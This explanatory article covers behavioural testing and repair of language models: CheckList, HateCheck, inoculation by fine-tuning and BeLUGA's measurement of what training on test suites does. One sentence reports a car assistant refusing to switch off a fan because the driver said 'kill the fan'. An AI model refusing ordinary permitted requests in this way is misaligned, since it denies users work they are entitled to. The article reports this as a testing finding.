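# Functionality learning and model patching: repairing specific failures in language models

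## How behavioural tests identify a specific failure

Functionality learning is the practice of correcting one known, narrowly defined failure in a trained machine-learning model, usually by training it a little further on examples of the behaviour it gets wrong. Most of the work concerns language models, from small classifiers that sort sentences into categories to the large models behind chatbots. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) lists model patching, model debugging, behavioural learning and inoculation as synonyms, though inoculation has since gained a second meaning. Other researchers call it model repair. The term "patching" comes from software development. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) defines it strictly, as raising accuracy on specific tasks without lowering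 it on tasks where the model is already adequate. A patch can change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), add a component to it, or just reword its instructions.

A sentiment classifier, which labels sentences as positive or negative, can get more than 90% of its ordinary test set right and still label "The movie was not good" as positive. This is an illustrative example from Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, but real models have bugs of this kind. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested Google's commercial sentiment model on short sentences that negate a positive word, such as "I didn't love the food", and it got 76.4% of them wrong.

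A developer can miss such a basic failure because models are usually judged by their average accuracy on general data, meaning held-out examples from the same source as the training data (papers call them i.i.d. data, for "independent and identically distributed"). If a behaviour appears in 2% of those examples, a model can get it wrong every time and lose only two percentage points. Measuring accuracy on just the relevant examples can also miss the failure. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research models of the time, after training them on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. BERT scored 92.7% on SST-2. About 18% of the 872 sentences in the validation set contain a negation, and BERT scored 91.5% on those, making about 13 mistakes. Yet it failed 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

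BERT made no mistakes on plain airline sentences with a strongly positive or negative adjective, so the change of subject from films to air travel probably doesn't explain its failures. More likely, reviewers who write "not" usually leave other clues to their verdict, and a model can learn to rely on those. Held-out reviews contain the same clues, so the shortcut works there too. RoBERTa failed 7.2% of the same test sentences. It scored only two points higher than BERT on SST-2, so no one could have predicted such a large difference from the average scores.

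Much larger models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the question correctly without the negation, it repeated that answer (here, "Madrid") to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

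### Test cases, functionalities and pass rates

Behavioural testing replaces a single average score with many small, separate measurements. It comes from software engineering, where testers examine what a program does with chosen inputs and ignore how it works inside. It can therefore be used on a commercial model whose weights and training data are secret.

The smallest unit is the *test case*, which pairs an input with the behaviour a correct model should show. For example, a model should label "The movie was not good" as negative. Test cases that check the same narrow behaviour make up a *functionality*, such as "the negation of a positive statement is negative". Related functionalities form a *functionality class*, such as negation, fairness or robustness to typos, and the whole collection is a *test suite*. The *pass rate* of a functionality is the fraction of its test cases on which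 the model behaves as expected. Luz de Araujo and Roth score a whole suite by the plain mean of its pass rates, so a functionality with thirty cases counts as much as one with three thousand. This mean can hide a failing functionality, just as accuracy can, so a tester should read the individual pass rates.

For a classifier, computing b(t) means comparing two labels. Free text is harder to mark. Any city except Madrid is an acceptable answer to the Spanish question, but "Tuesday" is not, so Yoon and colleagues checked first whether the answer had changed and then whether the new one was still of the right type. Where no such rule exists, testers often use a second language model to mark the answers, but that model has its own biases, such as favouring long answers. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) therefore uses the model alongside fixed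 rules, reference answers and human judges.

### CheckList's three types of test

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for deciding what to test. The tester draws up a table with linguistic capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns. The method suggests ten capabilities to start with, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events and the handling of names.

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple inputs with known correct labels, much like a unit test in software. Testers usually write a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", list words for each slot, and have a program generate every combination. The 76.4% failure rate of Google's model was measured on inputs generated from this template.

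An *invariance test* needs no correct label. It changes something that ought not to matter and checks that the prediction stays put. Swapping San Jose for Denver in a tweet to an airline should leave the sentiment alone, but location swaps of this kind changed the Google model's prediction in 20.8% of cases. (A change counted as a failure only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1, which excludes trivial wobbles.)

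A *directional expectation test* changes an input in a way that should move the output in one direction, or at least not in the other. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. After additions like this, the Google model's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Directional expectation and invariance tests can both run on large amounts of unlabelled text because they compare a model's predictions with each other.

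The method finds bugs that experienced teams have missed. Microsoft's sentiment team already had its own benchmarks for negation and other known problems, but it still found many unknown bugs in a session of about five hours with CheckList, some in areas those benchmarks covered. In a separate experiment, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found 2.2 bugs worth fixing on average, those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. With only six people in each group, the exact numbers deserve little weight, but most of the gain seems to come from being reminded what to look for.

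### HateCheck's design

CheckList leaves its users to choose which functionalities to test. In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) chose them systematically for hate speech detection. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They collected 59 candidate functionalities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful posts to object to them, so *HATECHECK* includes a functionality for this.

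The team cut the list to 29 functionalities using two criteria. Each functionality had to be testable on a single English text without further context, and its cases had to have one clearly correct label. The second criterion excluded humour, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. The team then wrote 3,901 test cases, most of them from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, with five annotators per case. Fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label on 22 cases. The team removed these and every other case from the same templates, to keep the number of cases equal across groups, which left 3,728.

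Of the 29 functionalities, 18 contain hateful statements and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them. "I hate immigrants" has its counterpart in "I love immigrants". Without the counterparts, a model that flags every mention of immigrants would look excellent. The results for two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, show how much depends on the pairing:

| Hateful functionality / harmless contrast | Perspective, % correct | SiftNinja, % correct |
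|---|---|---|
| Slurs / slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 66.0 / 28.4 | 50.0 / 18.5 |
| Hate with profanity / harmless profanity | 100.0 / 98.0 | 1.4 / 100.0 |
| Negated positive statement / negated hateful statement | 96.4 / 3.8 | 2.9 / 96.2 |

Perspective distinguished hateful from non-hateful swearing but classified the harmless sentence "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful. SiftNinja classified nearly everything as non-hateful, so it would have looked like the better product if only the harmless cases had been tested. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because 68.8% of the cases in HateCheck are hateful. A program that always answered "hateful" would have beaten both of the BERT classifiers in the study, which scored 63.2% and 60.2%.

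Language models that work from written instructions still struggled with the harmless contrasts. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), all three models had their highest error rate on text that quotes hate in order to condemn it: 94% for Llama-3, 85% for Flan-T5 and 77% for Mistral. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes a similar mistake outside content moderation, in which a car assistant running on GPT-5 refused to switch off some equipment, probably because the driver had said "kill the fan".

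According to the HateCheck paper, passing a test shows that a model lacks one particular weakness, but does not establish a general strength. The suite covers only English. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adds similar tests in Southeast Asian languages, including Tagalog and Thai.

### Fine-tuning and prompts

A failing functionality shows a developer what to repair, and there are two basic ways to repair it. One is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. A language model first acquires its weights in pre-training, by predicting words in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. The training program runs a batch of examples through the model, computes a loss (a number that grows as the output departs from the desired one), shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and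 moves on to the next batch. BERT became a sentiment classifier this way, from some 67,000 labelled sentences. To repair its trouble with negation, a developer could fine-tune it again on negated sentences with the right labels. But the same weights also handle every other input, and Ilharco and colleagues warn of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a fine-tuned model does badly on tasks it used to do well.

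A prompt is the text a language model responds to. In a chat product, it usually includes text from the user and a *system prompt*, which the developer writes and which comes before the conversation and applies throughout it. A prompt for a classification task may contain a task description, a few solved examples, and instructions for particular cases, such as the instruction in Luz de Araujo and Roth's work on specification instructions that typos in a question are irrelevant to the answer. Editing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so people can do it without training the model or having access to its internals. The correction applies only while the text is in the prompt, and only to the extent that the model follows it.

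### The repair cycle

With either tool, the work follows a routine that programmers will recognise:

1. Find a failure, by testing or from a user's complaint.
2. Define its scope: which inputs does it affect, and which similar inputs does the model handle correctly?
3. Change the model or its prompt.
4. Retest the failure.
5. Test everything else.

Developers are most tempted to skip the second step, but a mistake there leads them to repair the wrong problem. BERT failed 98.4% of CheckList's tests on negated neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private". It also failed 94.6% of the tests on neutral sentences without negation, because its training data had only two labels, positive and negative. Developers who blamed negation and trained BERT on more sentences with "not" would not have fixed the failure.

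Wang and Song (2026) complete the full cycle once in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They ran HateCheck on four current language models from Chinese developers, all of which scored above 95% in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on hateful and on harmless cases). They then compared statements that differ only in the group they name. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups. The misses were spread over 13 functionalities, so the failure was specific to the group and not to one way of expressing hate. The model's explanations were consistent with this. In 22 of the 30 templates concerned, they described the statement about women as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group.

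Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. On the retest, the gap for women was 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The other tests showed that the model's excess misses for immigrants had risen from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model now let through 13 hateful statements that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition, which mentions national origin but not immigration status, did not list immigrants. When a patch causes a new failure or brings back an old one, developers call it a *regression*.

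A repair should be tested on unseen cases of the same failure, because a model can memorise the sentences used to repair it. *Neuron Patching* (2023) likewise uses a small "patch set" for the repair and a separate "probe set" to check how far the effects reach.

A repair should carry over to related behaviour. A classifier that has learned to handle "The movie was not good" should also do better on "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", where the negation is much further from the word it reverses. Researchers estimate how well a repair carries over by testing the model on *held-out functionalities*, which they leave out of the repair. In a stricter version, they hold out a whole functionality class. The held-out functionalities stand in for behaviour the suite doesn't test, since no suite is complete. For example, Luz de Araujo and Roth observe that CheckList's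 sentiment suite checks that changing a person's name leaves the prediction alone, but has no such check for the names of organisations.

A repair can break other behaviours. Suppose a classifier has learned to answer "negative" whenever it meets the word "not". It will pass every new sentence of the "not good" kind but get "The food is not poor" wrong. Detecting such damage requires rerunning the rest of the suite and testing the model on general data. The suite's short artificial sentences may not reveal damage to ordinary text, and general data may have too few examples of a rare behaviour to show that it has been damaged.

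## Inoculation by fine-tuning as a diagnosis

The right repair for a failed test depends on why the model failed, which the test alone doesn't show. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) distinguishes two causes. The training data may have a *blind spot*, with too few examples of a behaviour the model could have learned. Or the model may have a *weakness*, meaning models of its kind can't learn the behaviour. More data will fix a blind spot but won't help much with a weakness. Both problems can occur together.

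Liu and colleagues fine-tune the model on a small amount of the difficult data and measure how well it adapts. The name comes from vaccination, with the difficult examples as the pathogen. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shares little with this method except the name; its technique asks for an unwanted trait during training in order to suppress it later. Liu and colleagues wanted to interpret test results, but fine-tuning on the difficult data is also a small repair, so their experiments show what such repairs do.

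### The procedure

The method needs an original dataset, with separate training, development and test parts, and a challenge dataset that concentrates on one kind of difficulty.

1. Train the model on the original training data.
2. Test it on the original and the challenge test sets. The difference between the two scores is the *performance gap*.
3. Fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples. Liu and colleagues used up to 1,000.
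4. Stop when the score on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the dose.
5. Retest the model on both test sets.

Deciding when to stop fine-tuning by the score on the original development set avoids using any challenge examples beyond the dose, and it checks that the model hasn't forgotten its original task. But Liu and colleagues did use the challenge set to choose the learning rate, which sets how far each update shifts the weights. For each dose, they tried several rates and reported the challenge score of whichever did best on that set, so the scores are a little optimistic.

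If fine-tuning closes the gap between the original and challenge scores and the original score holds, the diagnosis is a blind spot in the training data. If neither score moves, the diagnosis is a weakness in the model. If the original score falls, the diagnosis is a conflict between the two datasets, whatever happens to the challenge score. For example, the labels may occur in different proportions, or an accidental clue may give away the answer in one dataset but not in the other. Results can also fall between these cases.

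### Results on six challenge datasets

Five of the six challenge datasets concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), rules it out, or does neither. These three labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. The original dataset was MultiNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs, and the models were ESIM and the simpler DA. The sixth dataset, Adversarial SQuAD, tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage. For this dataset, Liu and colleagues used BiDAF and QANet, which, like ESIM and DA, are older than BERT.

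| Challenge dataset | What makes it difficult | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples; original score held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Same as for word overlap |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change in either score |
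| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples and DA with 750; original scores fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence added to the end of the passage | BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap with 400 examples; original score fell by 7% |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set. They were probably enough because every negation example contains the same added phrase, so the model only had to learn that the phrase changes nothing. The failure does seem to be a blind spot, but a narrow one. The dataset shows that an irrelevant "not" confused the model, but it doesn't test sentences in which the "not" matters, so closing the gap doesn't prove that the model now understands negation.

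The two datasets on which nothing changed are weaker evidence than they seem. ESIM scored only 2.5% lower on length mismatch than on the original test, so fine-tuning had little room to help. The result for spelling errors is more convincing. ESIM reads whole words, which could explain why misspellings confuse it, so Liu and colleagues also built a version that reads individual characters, but it did not adapt either. Even so, fine-tuning on more examples might have worked.

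### How three rules imitate arithmetic

The numerical result looks like the most impressive of the six. A typical premise states that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and the hypothesis that he has less than 750 pounds. It seemed unlikely that ESIM had learned to reason about quantities from 100 such pairs, so Liu and colleagues looked for an easier way to get the answers right. The dataset has 7,596 pairs, with exactly a third under each label. They found three rules, to be applied in order:

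| Rule | Pairs covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Otherwise, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |

Together the rules get 6,233 pairs right, or 82%, without comparing any numbers, though they get the cement example wrong. The closed gap is therefore not evidence that ESIM learned arithmetic, although this doesn't prove that it learned these particular rules. Rules like these could also explain the drop in the original score, since a hypothesis containing "more than" is not usually neutral in ordinary text.

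The antonym stress test has an even simpler shortcut. The correct label is always "contradiction", so a model can get every example right by always giving that answer. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict their method to challenge data with fairly balanced labels. But the numerical dataset had a shortcut even though its labels were perfectly balanced overall. The labels also need to be balanced among examples that share a conspicuous feature, such as the words "more than".

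### Whether the model learned the behaviour or the dataset

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested numerical reasoning again with BERT, using sentence pairs generated from templates. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, got 39.8% of these pairs right. After training on a further 10,000 examples, it seemed to have learned the task, although its MultiNLI score eventually fell by up to 6.5%. By the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, that success points to a blind spot in the original training data, though an experimenter who stopped at 1,000 examples might have concluded that the model was at fault.

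Rozen and colleagues then restricted the training numbers to the range 30–49. BERT did well on new sentences with numbers in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving. Twenty numbers form only 400 ordered pairs, so BERT could have memorised the larger number in each pair. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the model has an inherent weakness after all. That conclusion may be too strong, because BERT came close to perfect accuracy after 100,000 examples in their earlier experiment, which drew training and test numbers from 2 to 999. Fine-tuning on more varied numbers may therefore teach BERT a more general way to compare them.

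Their other test case generalised better. BERT had to distinguish pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" from pairs where the rewording changes the meaning. At first it answered "entailment" almost every time. After fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, it got about 90% of the contradictions right, while its performance on MultiNLI fell by about 2%. It did just as well with verbs that were not in those examples. But when the examples contained only simple sentences, it did worse on complex ones. A repair can therefore generalise in one respect but not another, so developers have to test each separately.

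*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied the broader shortcut of assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. Its test set, HANS, includes pairs such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". BERT labelled every pair of this type as an entailment. Its training data, MultiNLI, contained little evidence against the shortcut, with 2,158 pairs that fit it and 261 that contradict it.

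They added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI and retrained the model on the whole collection. This was a much bigger intervention than a dose of a few hundred. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. But HANS has only thirty sentence types, which BERT might simply have memorised. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training five times, leaving out six types each time, and tested BERT on the missing ones:

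| Sentence type left out of the added data | Correct answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailed | 100% | 0% |
| "The athlete who the judges admired called the manager" / "The judges admired the athlete" | Entailed | 98% | 20% |
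| "The actor and the professor shouted" / "The professor shouted" | Entailed | 98% | 38% |

BERT had stopped relying on the old shortcut in the first case, but in the other three it now rejected valid inferences it had previously accepted. McCoy and colleagues have a likely explanation for the passive sentences. The added data still contained many passives whose correct label was "not entailed", and BERT may have learned to give that label to all of them. Any repair that shows a model only one side of a contrast could cause the same regression. Outside HANS, the full set of additions greatly improved BERT's accuracy on short sentences in a separate dataset about comparisons, and modestly improved it on long ones. Luz de Araujo and Roth later tested held-out functionalities more systematically.

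### What a loss on the original test means

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, applied inoculation to a RoBERTa model they had trained to judge statements about Wikipedia tables. They changed details in the statements so that the correct label flipped, for example by giving an album a length of 56 minutes instead of 46. The model got 51.5% of the flipped cases right. Fine-tuning on 100 altered examples raised this to 57.9%, and using 200 or 300 did no better. Accuracy on the standard test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%, and scores on two harder test sets also fell. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the model had been using accidental clues in the original data that no longer worked in the altered examples.

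The lack of neutral statements in the altered examples may be a simpler explanation for much of this loss. On original examples with the other two labels, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, so most of the loss was probably on neutral ones. The missing label can't explain everything, because in a second experiment, with altered tables, accuracy on the other two labels also fell, from 72.0% to about 66%.

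The composition of the dose also matters. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) used the same table dataset and five kinds of altered statement, with 500 training examples of each. A dose of altered numbers raised RoBERTa's accuracy on such statements from 67.2% to 85.4%, and it also helped with altered locations. But accuracy fell from 57.3% to 47.3% on typos and from 72.7% to 62.1% on the original test. Mixing all five kinds into a single dose kept accuracy on the original test at 72.6% and still raised accuracy on numbers to 82.0%. The harm therefore came from training on the number examples alone. A developer who saw only the first result would have wrongly concluded that those examples unavoidably conflicted with the original data.

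### Choosing the examples in the dose

In Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always comes last. Liu and colleagues suspected that BiDAF had learned to exploit its position. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, checked for this with a small ELECTRA model by shuffling the sentences in each passage. They also compared ways of choosing the examples to inoculate with. Their *cartographic* method trains the model on the challenge set for five passes and selects the examples on which its score varies most. These are the ambiguous examples, which the model gets right on some passes and wrong on others.

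The scores below are F1, which measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer. TriviaQA is a separate set of trivia questions.

| Dose | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 500 ambiguous examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

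The ambiguous examples almost eliminated the gap. But with either dose, the improvement was much smaller once the misleading sentence could be anywhere, which suggests that part of the improvement depended on its position. Chen and Tanrikulu write that their method does less harm to other benchmarks than a random dose, but their scores on SQuAD and TriviaQA are slightly lower with it. They also don't mention holding out part of the challenge set for testing. If they tested the model on questions from its dose, it could have memorized some of the answers, and shuffling the passages would not have revealed this.

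### Large language models

A general-purpose language model has no single original dataset, so an experimenter has to choose which other abilities to retest, and that choice can affect whether a repair looks harmless. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept its scores on a knowledge test and a common-sense test after fine-tuning on negation and hedging, but did worse on school arithmetic.

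Small doses of fine-tuning data can still be enough. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a method that automatically searches for a model's errors and then fine-tunes the model on them. For both models in the experiment, accuracy on error-prone questions improved with up to 150 to 200 examples, after which the benefit shrank. Scores on general questions stayed stable.

The negation study by Yoon and colleagues shows how a large model can pass this kind of test without learning the behaviour. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on negated questions such as the one about the capital of Spain. This raised the rate at which it changed its answer in response to the negation from 58% to 97%. On five datasets it hadn't trained on, the rate rose from 47% to 87%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, and its average on general benchmarks fell by about one point.

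By the 2019 criteria, this is a nearly perfect example of a blind spot. However, Yoon and colleagues also measured how varied the answers were, and the share that differed from the most common answer of their type fell from 91% to 8%. Gemma had learned to give a few stock answers, which are usually acceptable because almost any city is not the capital of Spain. When the answer it had to avoid was the one it already favoured under negation, it changed its answer in only 19% of cases, down from 34% before the repair.

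Yoon and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the original model by comparing its internal activity on successes and failures. One component normally reduces attention to the word "Spain", which makes "Madrid" less likely. It was active in both cases, but its effect was weaker in the failures. The model already had a mechanism for negation, but it was too weak to overcome a confident answer. This diagnosis is more specific than a blind spot or an inability to learn.

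## What training on a test suite does to untested behaviour

A test suite that exposes a failure also supplies labelled examples of it, often thousands, and a developer can train the model on them. Luz de Araujo and Roth note that developers who ignore the test results during training lose a chance to improve the model, but training on the tests may produce a model that has learned little beyond how to pass them. Its high pass rates would then be no guide to how it behaves outside the tests.

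Holding back some test cases for a final check isn't enough to show that a model has learned the behaviour being tested. If one template produces both "I didn't love the food" and "I didn't love the seat", a model trained on one sentence will probably get the other right, whatever it has learned about negation. Holding out whole functionalities is a better check, and Luz de Araujo and Roth did this systematically, first with HateCheck and a year later with three of the CheckList suites.

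### Training hate speech classifiers on HateCheck

In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) started with two BERT classifiers, one trained on a collection of 24,783 tweets and the other on a different collection of 99,996. Only 5% to 6% of the tweets in each collection are hateful. The researchers then fine-tuned both classifiers on part of HateCheck, whose 29 functionalities form 11 classes, and repeated the experiment with different parts left out.

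| Left out of the training | Number of splits | Change in accuracy on what was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual test cases only | 1 | Large rise |
| One functionality | 29 | Rise |
| One target group, such as Muslims | 7 | Larger rise |
| One functionality class, such as negation | 11 | Small fall, possibly due to chance |

The repair carried over to new functionalities, but mostly when the training data included others from the same class. HateCheck, for example, has two negation functionalities. If one was left out of the training data, the classifier still trained on the other, but if the whole class was left out, it had no negation tests to train on.

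The result for target groups is less impressive than it looks, because HateCheck uses the same templates for all seven groups and changes only the group's name. But the improvement may have gone beyond the suite. The classifier's probability for the correct label rose from 21% to 98% on one of the tweets, a hateful remark about men, a group that HateCheck doesn't cover.

Both classifiers got worse on ordinary tweets. Their macro F1 scores, 69.7% and 71.7% before the repair, fell by more than chance could explain. Macro F1 averages a classifier's separate scores on hateful and harmless texts, so the rare hateful tweets count as much as the common harmless ones. The classifiers did keep some of what they had learned before the repair, since a BERT model trained on HateCheck alone did far worse on the tweets.

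Luz de Araujo and Roth looked at the tweets whose predictions changed most after the repair. In one, somebody asks for a scholarship and puts a space between every letter. The classifier's probability for the correct label, "non-hateful", fell from 98.5% to 1.4%. HateCheck includes hateful sentences spaced out in this way, because people use the trick to get past moderation software, but no harmless ones. All five of its functionalities for unusual spelling contain only hateful sentences, so a classifier can pass them by treating odd spelling as a sign of hate. HateCheck's threats are also all hateful, and the probability of "non-hateful" fell from 98.2% to 0.4% for a tweet boasting about shooting someone, which human annotators had labelled non-hateful.

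The missing contrasts did little harm while people used the suite only for testing, but models trained on it learned a false rule. The proportion of labels may also have mattered, since more than two thirds of HateCheck is hateful. Training gave extra weight to the rarer label to compensate, but that corrects only for imbalance within each dataset.

### How BeLUGA measures the side effects

The HateCheck study covered one task, one type of test and one order of training. Luz de Araujo and Roth generalised it in 2023 as BeLUGA, short for Behavioural Learning Unified Generalisation Analysis. They applied it to three tasks for which Ribeiro and colleagues had published CheckList suites:

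| Task | General data | General training examples | Suite training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | SST-2, film reviews | 67,000 | 89,000 |
| Paraphrase identification | QQP, pairs of questions from the website Quora | 363,000 | 103,000 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, questions about Wikipedia passages | 87,000 | 35,000 |

In paraphrase identification, the model classifies two questions as having the same meaning or not. In reading comprehension, it picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. All the models were versions of BERT.

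#### A loss for each type of test

A minimum functionality test comes with a correct label, so a model can be trained on it like any other labelled example. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

An invariance test has no correct label, so the loss compares the model's predictions for the original and the changed input. If the model gives label k the probability p_k on the original and q_k on the changed version, the loss is

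−Σ p_k log q_k,

summed over the labels. Suppose a sentiment model gives an original tweet a 0.9 probability of being positive. If changing the name of a city leaves that at 0.9, the loss is 0.33. If the probability drops to 0.4, the loss is 0.88. The loss reaches zero only when the model puts all its probability on the same label both times, and it doesn't matter which label that is. As a result, a model can do perfectly on this loss by giving one confident answer to everything.

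In reading comprehension, editing the passage can change the answer's position. For example, replacing "Chicago" with "Los Angeles" in a passage about Paul's journey from Chicago to New York moves "New York" one word to the right. The loss therefore compares the model's outputs only for the words that appear in both versions.

For a directional expectation test, the loss is −log(1 − ε), where ε is how far the prediction moved in the wrong direction. If adding "You are lame." to a tweet raises the probability of "positive" from 0.3 to 0.7, ε is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. If the probability falls or stays the same, the loss is zero. The directional tests for paraphrases use the usual loss instead, because changing the country in one of two otherwise matching questions makes them different questions, which gives the pair a correct label.

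The directional tests for sentiment were of little use. Some check that a weakening phrase, such as "I used to think", doesn't make the model more confident. But BERT's average confidence on the suite was already 0.97, so it could hardly rise, and the loss was close to zero from the start. These tests also use a model's confidence as a measure of how strong a sentiment is, but a good model could be completely sure that a lukewarm review is positive.

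#### Four ways to combine the data

BeLUGA compares four training procedures:

- **General data only.** This is the baseline, with no repair.
- **Suite last.** The model trains on general data and then on the suite alone, as in the HateCheck study.
- **One mixture.** The model trains once, on general and suite data together.
- **General data, then the mixture.** The model trains on general data and then on both together.

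#### Scores for tested and untested behaviour

The *seen* score is the average pass rate on new test cases of functionalities that were in the training data. To get the *held-out functionality* score, the experimenters remove one functionality from the training data, train the model and test it on the missing functionality, then repeat this with a separate training run for each functionality. They do the same with whole classes for the *held-out class* score, and with whole test types (minimum functionality, invariance or directional tests) for the *held-out test type* score.

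BeLUGA then combines each suite score s with the score on general data d:

G = 2sd / (s + d).

G is the harmonic mean of the model's scores on the suite and on general data, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model that scores 90 on the suite and 10 on general data has an ordinary average of 50 but a G of 18, so the model can't make up for losing performance on its original task by passing more tests.

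Reading comprehension shows why this matters. The baseline model gave exactly the right answer to 84.58% of SQuAD questions. After training on the suite last, it managed 3.82%, and its G for seen functionalities was 7.33. Rearranging the formula gives the pass rate on the suite:

s = Gd / (2d − G) = (7.33 × 3.82) / (7.64 − 7.33) ≈ 90.

Because the published figures are rounded, the model's true pass rate on the suite could be anywhere from about 86% to 95%, yet it answered fewer than 4% of ordinary questions correctly. The same calculation gives the baseline a pass rate of only 56% on the suite, so a developer who looked only at those results would have thought the repair was excellent.

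### Gains and losses on the three tasks

The same rearrangement turns the other G scores into pass rates. The table gives these as percentages for plain fine-tuning. The baseline was not trained on the suite, so it has a single pass rate.

| Task and training | General data | Seen | Held-out functionality | Held-out class | Held-out test type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment**, baseline | 91.74 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
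| Suite last | 82.34 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 55 |
| One mixture | 91.28 | 97 | 91 | 71 | 59 |
| General, then mixture | 90.83 | 97 | 89 | 72 | 60 |
| **Paraphrase**, baseline | 91.28 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Suite last | 89.36 | 98 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| One mixture | 91.87 | 96 | 68 | 60 | 64 |
| General, then mixture | 91.79 | 97 | 70 | 65 | 64 |
| **Reading**, baseline | 84.58 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Suite last | 3.82 | 90 | 45 | 34 | 24 |
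| One mixture | 85.45 | 98 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| General, then mixture | 83.41 | 97 | 58 | 51 | 51 |

The seen scores are at least 90 in every case, even for the model that could no longer answer questions, so they can't be used to tell a good repair from a disastrous one.

Among the tasks, sentiment analysis improved most on behaviour left out of the training. The pass rate rose from 61% to about 90% on held-out functionalities, and to between 71% and 80% on held-out classes. Some of this improvement probably has little to do with language skills such as negation. Training on almost any part of the suite gives BERT examples of neutral sentences, which its two-label training data lacked, and these would help on the held-out parts too.

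Paraphrase identification gained 5 to 9 points on held-out functionalities and almost nothing on held-out classes. In reading comprehension, training with general data in the mix left scores on held-out functionalities roughly unchanged and made those on held-out classes slightly worse. A developer who trained this model on a suite would therefore fix the listed behaviours, but should expect no improvement in kinds of behaviour the suite doesn't cover.

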